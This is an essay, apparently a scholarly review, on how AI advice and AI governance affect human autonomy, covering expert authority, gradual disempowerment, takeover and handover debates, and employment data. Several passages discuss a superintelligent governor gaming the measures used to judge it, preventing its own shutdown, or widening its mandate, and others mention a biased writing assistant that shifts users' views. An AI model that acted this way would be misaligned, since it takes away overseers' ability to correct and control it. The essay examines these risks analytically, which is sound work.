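An invented example shows how much Ruth's opinion should count. She and her adviser each answer the same yes-or-no question. Ruth is right 60% of the time and the adviser is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

adviser right, Ruth wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

Ruth right, adviser wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

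So when they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. When they agree, it is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%.

Someone who practised preemption would be 90% confident in both cases. Ruth does better by weighing her own view, because disagreeing with the adviser should lower her confidence slightly and agreeing should raise it somewhat. Jäger reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's more general argument that an authority's word and an independent good reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's word alone. In practice, if an operation were worth the risk only when the diagnosis was at least 88% likely to be correct, Ruth should go ahead if she agrees with the adviser and get a second opinion if she doesn't.

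But even when they disagree, Ruth shouldn't bet on her own answer. Her opinion counts for less as the adviser improves. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 98.5% of the cases where they disagree and 99.3% of those where they agree, so Ruth would do almost the same thing under either view of deference.

The assumption that their errors are independent is important, because Ruth may have learned much of what she knows from the adviser. Suppose their accuracy stays the same, but Ruth now shares eight out of every ten of the adviser's errors. Over a hundred questions, they will both be right on 58 and both be wrong on 8. When they agree, the adviser is therefore right only 88% of the time, which is less than its usual 90%, so her agreement is no longer a check on it. Independent thinking can thus help people catch errors even when each person is unreliable, though this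 benefit also shrinks as the AI gets better.

Anyone who wants Ruth to keep thinking for herself therefore needs reasons besides accuracy. One is understanding. As Jäger points out, good teachers usually want pupils to see where they went wrong and why, not to throw away their own reasons and copy the teacher's conclusion. Another is that the example assumes a question with a correct answer that somebody else could know, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Whether I want children may not be that kind of question.

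### Whether a choice made on advice is one's own

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that using AI support to make decisions can damage a person's competence or authenticity, the two components of autonomy.

Their argument about competence concerns people's ability to tell when their own thinking is going wrong. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because the image would be inaccurate. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs, and can give wildly wrong answers in very confident terms. With no feeling of doubt to guide her, Ruth may trust bad advice and reject good advice. Lange's rule has the same problem, since a user can't apply its exceptions without noticing them.

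Buijsman and colleagues think a person can lose a skill without losing freedom. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better software with an AI than they ever did alone. Depending on a tool for one task can increase a person's overall autonomy by helping them reach larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values. On this account, much of Ruth's autonomy depends on whether she can still supervise what she hands over. She would supervise very little if she adopted an AI's answers as her own with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

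On one kind of account, a choice is authentic if it fits the values the person holds at the time. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she may unknowingly act against her own commitment to fairness. A choice based on good advice easily meets this standard, and may even express Ruth's values more fully than a bad guess of her own would.

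However, an AI adviser may have changed the values of the person it advises. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a deliberately biased AI writing assistant. Both the participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to lean the assistant's way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% noticed when it contradicted that view.

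The experiment shows that people often don't notice such influence, but not that they can't. Participants could have reconsidered immediately if the researchers had told them about the bias. Parents, friends and newspapers also change people's values without their noticing, and if that made a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have authentic values. The worry is more serious if Ruth consults one adviser for decades and also relies on it to tell her whether she has changed. Buijsman and colleagues expect unnoticed shifts to build up in this way, but the experiments they cite are too short to test that.

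### The adviser as part of Ruth's mind

A more radical reply is that Ruth's adviser isn't an outside influence. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook, and looks up a museum's address there when he wants to visit. They argued that the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for others. If so, an AI that Ruth uses constantly might be part of her mind, and relying on it would no more surrender her independence than relying on her memory does. *What Algorithms Reveal About Human Freedom* describes a related argument by the essayist Daniele Cavalli, who wants to give up the ideal of the wholly independent individual and see autonomy as a process involving brain, body and world.

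This reply works well for Ruth's calendar but less well for an adviser that tells her which career to choose, because Otto's notebook contains only what he has written in it, while the adviser reaches conclusions that she has never considered. The adviser also lacks warning signs. Buijsman and colleagues borrow Martin Heidegger's observation that we stop noticing a tool while it works and examine it when it breaks. Ruth might stop noticing her adviser and not examine it even while it was failing.

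The reply also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to show that Ruth is free. Nobody else edits Otto's notebook, but a company can change Ruth's adviser overnight. If the adviser is part of her mind, the company can change part of her mind without asking her, which makes it matter more who controls the adviser.

### What makes an expert the boss

Ruth can stop consulting her adviser, but she can't opt out of the law. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

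A doctor knows more than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund uses religion to show why knowledge alone can't provide one. If one religion were true and knowing the truth entitled people to rule, its followers would have the right to rule everyone who sincerely doubted it. Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Many mistaken views count as qualified, but crazy or vicious ones don't.

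Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could toss a coin, which treats everybody equally because nobody can affect the outcome. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who disagrees with a verdict still may not release the convict, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. Similarly, he thinks democratic laws can bind people even when the laws are wrong, because democracy is better than chance and is the most reliable procedure that is also generally acceptable.

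Estlund defended this view in a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. He wrote in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that highly educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund argued that it would still be reasonable to suspect a factor nobody had considered. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right.

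The case of AI suggests that Estlund's argument isn't circular, because the argument doesn't guarantee a conclusion in favour of democracy. If all reasonable people came to trust an AI's political judgement as they trust a thermometer, the AI might be the most reliable procedure that was generally acceptable, and Estlund's principle would no longer rule it out. He conjectures that no scheme that ranks some citizens' knowledge above others' could gain such acceptance, but an AI that surpassed everyone wouldn't need to rank citizens.

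Estlund's worry about hidden bias would remain. A system could beat every expert on every available test and still have a moral slant that nobody had thought to test for. Its makers would also have had to give it some way of weighing values such as liberty and equality, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh them. So for now Estlund has a good answer to anyone who proposes that AI should rule, but that answer depends on people having grounds to doubt the AI, not on a principle that only humans may govern.

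### Authority as a service

AI could qualify as an authority more easily on Raz's account. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, says Raz's answer is roughly that you may be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway if someone else decides for you. Raz calls this the service conception, because an authority exists to serve the people who follow it.

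For Raz, besides producing better results, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people concerned, and the matter must be one in which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. The dose of a medicine easily meets the second condition, but Ruth's choice of a husband probably doesn't, even if the adviser could predict her happiness better than she can. Raz therefore allows that some decisions should be one's own, though people will disagree about which ones.

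For an AI to have authority over Ruth, she may also need to be able to tell whether that authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes Raz to require that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz is committed to such a condition. The condition would mean that people need some way to check a superintelligence's record, since otherwise it could have authority over people who had no way of finding out that it deserved any.

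It is already difficult to show that better judgement entitles human experts to be followed. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a pluralistic society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different experts. A much better AI might settle some disagreements about facts, but it could also make another objection more pressing. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's main test of legitimacy would not rule out a rational and expert dictator. Such a dictator has been mostly hypothetical until now, because real dictators tend to be neither rational nor expert.

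### Letting AI decide for the public

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask what would be wrong with a much better Multivac that knew in detail what everybody thought. They are optimistic about using language models to summarise people's considered opinions and reveal common ground, but argue that letting such judgements bind people would be "profoundly disempowering".

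They argue in part that the public has no single will for a machine to discover. In their example, seven voters rank three candidates in order of preference. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B beats A by nine points to eight. An AI that knew every voter's ranking would still need a rule for combining the rankings, and someone would have to choose that rule.

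Revel and Pénigaud also think that people would lose control. Anyone can understand how a vote is counted, and everyone knows that everyone else can too, but nobody can easily see how a language model weighs one person's opinion against another's. Citizens can hold officials to the principles they profess, but a language model can plausibly justify almost anything, so its explanations don't commit it to any future conduct. Finally, if people came to regard the AI as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to disagree with it, and permission they had meant to be conditional would become unconditional.

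Revel and Pénigaud's argument about understanding seems too strong. They say people can't commit to something they don't understand, yet patients validly consent to anaesthetics even though specialists don't fully understand how they work. Researchers may also learn to explain how models reach their conclusions. But however good the models became, people would still face the problem of choosing a rule and would still need to be able to withdraw their permission.

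### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a superintelligent governor under about the most favourable conditions that a sceptic could grant. The AI at least tries to do the job it has been given. A constitution limits it to a specific task, such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Human governments keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost then applies six tests, and finds structural failures in four of them:

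| Dimension | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons given for its decisions? | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Serious problems, which technical progress might solve |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
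| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

Resilience is a problem because a single system is a single point of failure, though Rost suggests that several AIs could check each other. The legitimacy problem is harder. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is *opaque*, because people lack the tools to inspect it, from reasoning that is *incomprehensible*, because no human could follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be exhausting, but a diligent citizen could follow it. Rost thinks that if a superintelligence could use only reasoning that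 people can follow, it would lose the advantage they appointed it for.

That last claim is doubtful, since a solution can be very hard to find but fairly easy to understand once found. An AI's reasoning may be incomprehensible, but superior ability alone doesn't make it so.

Rost argues that republicans concerned with non-domination usually respond to unchecked power by reforming the institution that holds it. If the power comes from the gap in ability itself, it is unclear what they should reform, or what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms them.

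Rost traces these failures to political theory's unstated assumption that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. Existing checks can fail separately. For example, parliament can still replace a central bank's leaders even if the bank explains itself badly. But legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail together if nobody can evaluate what the governor does, because each depends on that ability.

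One might object that Rost judges a non-democratic ruler by democratic standards, which it was bound to fail. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could have passed them. Rost also requires a proposal to pass all six tests, while admitting that real institutions don't pass all of them perfectly. Failing therefore doesn't by itself show that rule by AI would be worse than the arrangements people already accept. Rost heads an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, and declares this as a possible interest.

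### Courts and central banks

People already seem to live freely under institutions run by experts they couldn't outthink. Ruth would lose an argument about interest rates with any central banker, and most litigants would lose one about law with the judge. If Ruth can be free without matching a central banker, she may not need to match an AI either.

Rost answers that the gap between central bankers and those who oversee them is limited. Legislators have economists on their staff, and can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. Ruth can't do this herself, but others can do it for her. The objection therefore shows that being governed by cleverer people doesn't in itself make someone unfree. But it doesn't justify rule by a superintelligence, because no human economist or lawyer could check its reasoning on her behalf.

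Still, the example suggests that overseers don't strictly need minds comparable to those they oversee. Overseers of a central bank need to be able to tell when it is failing and to remove the people responsible, but they don't need to be able to do its job. Inflation figures are public, and checking a result is often much easier than producing it. People might be able to govern an AI in much the same way if it had a narrow task, results they could measure for themselves and a working off switch. Rost similarly suggests that any such AI should work only in areas where people can judge the outcomes.

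A superintelligence might foresee how people would measure its success and arrange for the figures to look good. An off switch would also be of little use if the system could prevent anyone from using it. In 458 BC, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it within sixteen days and then gave up his power. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was not vastly more capable than other Romans, that his community expected him to resign, and that he would have faced consequences if he hadn't. None of this would necessarily be true of an AI.

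The objection may also exaggerate how free people are under expert institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a law on collective action proposed by the European Commission, the unelected body that drafts EU legislation. This was the first time enough parliaments had objected to force a formal review. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of political support among governments as the reason, and the rules would have allowed it to carry on. The existence of such institutions is a poor argument for giving an AI similar powers if people have too little control over them.

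Even a strictly limited mandate might expand. Rost describes how legislatures that had seen an AI succeed in one area could reasonably vote to give it another, and then another. An emergency could lead the AI to exceed its mandate, and if it handled the emergency well, people would probably approve afterwards. Each step might be democratic and sensible by itself, yet elected governments could end up with very little left to decide.

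## Whether people lose power once AI can replace them

People might lose power because employers and governments no longer need them, even if nobody appoints an AI to govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This loss requires no plot or rebellious superintelligence, and it could occur even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked.

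### How being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep large institutions roughly aligned with their interests, partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. People also do this without trying, because institutions have always depended on human work and thought and would suffer if they neglected the people who supply them. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

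In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers get that money by working. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wants. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to more complex work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. AI may take over that judgement too, which would leave people with no more complex work to move on to.

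People could lose power even if no firm wants them to. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. A company can copy a trained AI system at once, while training a person takes years. Minimum wages and payroll taxes make human labour more expensive, and AI carries few comparable costs. Once people expect AI to do a job, they stop training for it, so employers have even fewer alternatives.

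Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed educated workers and a motivated army have had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI supplied the revenue, surveillance and policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

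The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to living things that need human hosts. An ideology that ruins all its believers eventually runs out of them, which limits the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, however, so it doesn't yet show that culture can spread without human interest.

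Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to restrain another would only move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for its taxes. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent such taxes, much as the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. People's loss of influence in the economy would therefore speed up their loss of influence in politics and culture, which would then make the economic loss harder to reverse.

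Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

This account explains why one protection might weaken, but not why all the others would fail. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence in many democracies, because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still need nearly everyone else. Nobody knows whether rights would survive if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position. The account also depends on AI improving until it can do most human work, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted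 progress.

### Bargaining power, exit and security

The effect on one person can begin long before a machine takes her job. Suppose Ruth keeps the accounts of a small firm. The firm won't pay her more than it would cost to get the same work done some other way, and she won't accept less than she could earn elsewhere. Suppose they always settle halfway between:

| Situation | Most the firm would pay | Least Ruth would accept | Her salary |
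|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person can do the job | $70,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| An AI system can do it for $56,000 a year | $56,000 | $50,000 | $53,000 |
| Other firms buy the system too, so other jobs pay less | $56,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| The price of the system falls to $30,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | No job |

Ruth's salary falls by a fifth while she still has the job. This happens even if the firm doesn't buy the system, as long as it could. Her options for leaving also shrink, because the same technology makes her replaceable at other firms. She can still resign or strike, but threatening to do so gives her little leverage if the firm would lose almost nothing without her.

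The figures would move the other way if AI helped Ruth serve more clients but couldn't work without her, because the firm would pay more to keep her. Both effects may occur, one after the other. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones.

Suppose Ruth loses her job and the government replaces her income with a payment of $60,000 a year. She may still be less secure than before. If a later government wanted to halve the payment, she could vote and protest, but she could no longer withhold work or taxes that it needed. A constitutional right to the payment, or shares in AI companies held in her own name, would make her more secure, though she would still rely on courts and officials to enforce her rights.

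This is one reason some economists would rather protect jobs than compensate people for losing them. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants governments to use the gains from AI to create work in caregiving, education and public services. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he writes in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). But jobs that a government creates mainly to keep people employed might give workers little more leverage than benefits would, because the government could stop funding either.

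### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that AI could gain power without people losing it, because there are two kinds of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and anyone who gains it illegitimately necessarily disempowers the other party. *Power to* do things is the capacity to act and achieve goals. A researcher who cures cancer gains this second kind without taking any from her patients, who also gain. People who expect AI systems to seek power mostly expect them to seek power to do things, because it is useful for almost any goal, so they need a further argument to show that humans would lose power.

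Bales supplies such arguments for three kinds of loss:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

People could suffer one of these without the others. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, Ruth's life might be as good as ever, but humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

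Bales thinks AI systems would have a strong motive to control people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human work or fear human resistance. Even then, trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer than forcing them. AI systems could also incapacitate people without controlling them, by taking resources that people need, but Bales expects this mainly if some systems have goals so open-ended that no amount of resources is enough. He considers the existing arguments for such strong assumptions speculative and concludes that the matter is unsettled.

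This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disempowerment follows automatically from AI's abilities. It is less effective against Kulveit and colleagues, because trade protects people only while they have something to sell, and gradual disempowerment would take that away. Many AI systems with modest goals might also together use up what people need, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bales sets this possibility aside because modelling it would take another paper. Still, his distinction shows what Kulveit and colleagues have to prove. In their milder scenario, Ruth may be able to do more than she can today, so she would be complaining about losing her share in collective decisions, not about becoming helpless.

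### Carvalho's tail risk

Bales asks what AI systems would do with power, while the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho worries more about the people who own those systems. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) retells an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt gains control of the United States by solving its problems. Carvalho takes the yogurt to stand for a new human elite, though most viewers would take it to stand for AI, and asks who would control the people who control the AI.

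He is exploring a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, which could come about through three processes:

1. Governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. These companies absorb much of the world economy and become entangled with the security services. They could then do to a whole country what strikers do to a factory, by withdrawing something it can't run without.
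2. Owners of capital stop needing workers, and military strength stops depending on population. Elites then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people whose work they don't need.
3. People who expect to lose to machines stop learning difficult skills and have fewer skilled people to learn from, so human ability itself declines.

Carvalho notes that only the first of the three processes depends on how well the leading companies can keep competitors out. Cheap, widely available AI would therefore spread economic power without making workers any more necessary. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts more generally that capital, resources and control over AI will come to matter overwhelmingly more than people do.

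Carvalho's second process assumes that elites support public services mainly out of self-interest. That is surely part of the reason, but he also mentions empathy and national identity, and his argument requires those to break down too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which booming growth hides people's loss of influence, but Carvalho thinks there might be no boom and that output could even shrink dramatically. If both paths are possible, economic growth is a poor guide to whether people are keeping their power.

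### Protected but politically powerless

Some people who work on AI expect humanity to hand over power deliberately. In November 2026, the writer Ruxandra Teslo described a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He expected that once superintelligence arrived, a hopefully benevolent AI would rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this but preferred it to everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider such a handover one of the better outcomes.

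Teslo objects that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She asks when most of humanity would have consented to this, what democracy could mean there, and how anyone could know beforehand that the AI was benevolent. She also argues that permanently handing control to AI would take the choice away from later generations, according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026). In Bales's terms, she warns of disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

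A conversation with one employee doesn't show that this view will come true, and Teslo herself says that people close to a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society. She estimates, without a survey, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and Williams (2026) repeats her figure in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected handover in late November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that the companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

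AI might also give people more political power. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, proposes using AI to reinvent self-government. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, agrees that AI could help people advocate for themselves, but thinks this would take a lot of deliberate work. An AI assistant could, for example, explain a planning law to a resident and draft a clearer objection for her, but that wouldn't give officials any new reason to listen to her.

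### States that live on oil

Governments funded by oil revenue are the closest historical example of rulers who can manage without their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such rulers become less responsive to their citizens, but political scientists have debated this for decades.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic afterwards, even after he allowed for income and their earlier level of democracy. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations, each of which has an obvious counterpart for AI. The first is that oil lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say. The second is that oil pays for security forces, and the third is that it brings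 growth without moving people into the skilled jobs that help them organise and press for rights.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many ways that a comparison between them can't capture. A monarchy that found oil might have stayed a monarchy without it. They used data from as far back as 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and whether it fell behind similar countries without those resources in becoming democratic. They found no such effect, and some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

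Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many producing countries took control of their industries. If oil harms democracy by making governments less dependent on their citizens, the harm should appear mainly after governments start receiving the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after the 1970s but not before. In a 2015 review of the research, Ross concluded that oil tends to prolong authoritarian rule. He is a party to the dispute, but the change in the 1970s is hard to explain if oil revenue has no effect.

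This gives the mechanism some support, but less than the comparison first suggests, because the evidence is mainly about dictatorships lasting longer, while the worry about AI is largely about democracies decaying. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The timing also suggests that the effect depends on who collects the money. If AI profits went mostly to private companies, governments might still need their citizens' taxes, and the danger would be closer to the one Carvalho describes.

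The risk from AI is in one respect greater than the example of oil states suggests, because those states still need human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. No government has yet been able to do without its people's taxes and their obedience at the same time.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They reject the view of AI that makes these scenarios seem close.

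"AI as Normal Technology" argues that capability is different from power. It says that humans dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, not their raw intelligence, and that people who use AI will become more capable too. The paper also doubts that there are many real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people, and predicts that AI won't do so at forecasting elections.

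They expect adoption to be slow because organisations need years to change how they work, even though a company can release a model in a day. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out for steam engines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

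Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how much control to give up to AI. Engineers already limit what software may do, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and expect markets as well as regulators to punish firms whose systems are out of control.

Their later writing narrows the disagreement. In a guide to their position published in September 2025, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. They argued that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. That November, in a joint statement with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that an AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore mainly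 addresses timing and today's systems, and doesn't claim that people would keep their bargaining power if AI could replace them at everything.

Events in 2026 have weakened the case for their doubts about AI's capability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the results of Microsoft's diagnostic system suggest that AI can far outperform most trained people at some demanding tasks. The distinction between capability and power has held up better. The proof gave nobody control over anyone, and the diagnostic system was tested on written cases, with no authority over patients' care.

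The claim about control remains unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that supervise AI poorly to lose money, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise it carefully to lose money, because competitors that don't will be faster and cheaper. Both could be right about different industries. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, which would test the claim more directly than counting jobs. The employee in Teslo's essay raises a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because being able to keep control does little for people who have chosen to give it up.

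### What employment data show so far

Employment figures are the best available test of whether adoption is slow. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit organisation RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Irwin and Brown, there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off.

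Only 700,000 of the 1.5 million is an actual fall. The rest is growth that would have occurred if the earlier trend had continued, so the size of the gap depends heavily on that trend. The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates had risen and companies had hired huge numbers of people during the pandemic. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the same year US interest rates began to climb, so the timing can't separate the two causes.

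Their figures on job advertisements are stronger evidence. In the year to June 2026, the share of vacancies open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed across the wider economy. However, that average includes the hiring boom after the pandemic, which may have been strongest in the same industries. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It runs retraining programmes, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the organisation's partners.

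*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. If AI caused these declines, they are what weaker bargaining power would look like at the start of a career. But a slump in hiring by technology firms would probably hurt many of the same graduates.

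In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared wages and employment across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of how people use Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations declined by 6.7% compared with the others, but they detected no effect on employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs, much as in the example of Ruth's salary.

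The study's method can identify the effect of AI only if wages in both groups would otherwise have moved together, and there is reason to doubt that they would have. The study found a 24.3% decline for service workers and no significant effect on top earners. But low-paid workers had received unusually fast pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal. A more convincing study would compare similar firms that faced the same interest rates and had hired at the same pace but adopted AI at different times.

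Official statistics may also miss some of the work that AI creates. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns that standard data don't capture jobs in new fields well. The Burning Glass Institute argues that AI is opening new routes between office jobs for people who can reach them, which would make it easier for those people to leave an employer.

So far, the data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption better than they fit a sudden replacement of workers. They are also compatible with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, in which pay and entry-level hiring would weaken before many people lost their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about people in general becoming unnecessary, and the economy still needs many people, having added 4.4 million jobs outside white-collar work since April 2023.

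## Experiments on reasoning, skill and persistence

Employment figures show whether firms still need people, but not whether those people still think for themselves at work. Experiments test this more directly. Researchers choose at random who gets an AI system, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the AI and not from differences in who likes using it. Some experiments test whether people notice when an AI is wrong, and others test how well people manage after losing access to it.

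### Following an AI that is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. They registered their hypotheses, then ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants attempted seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

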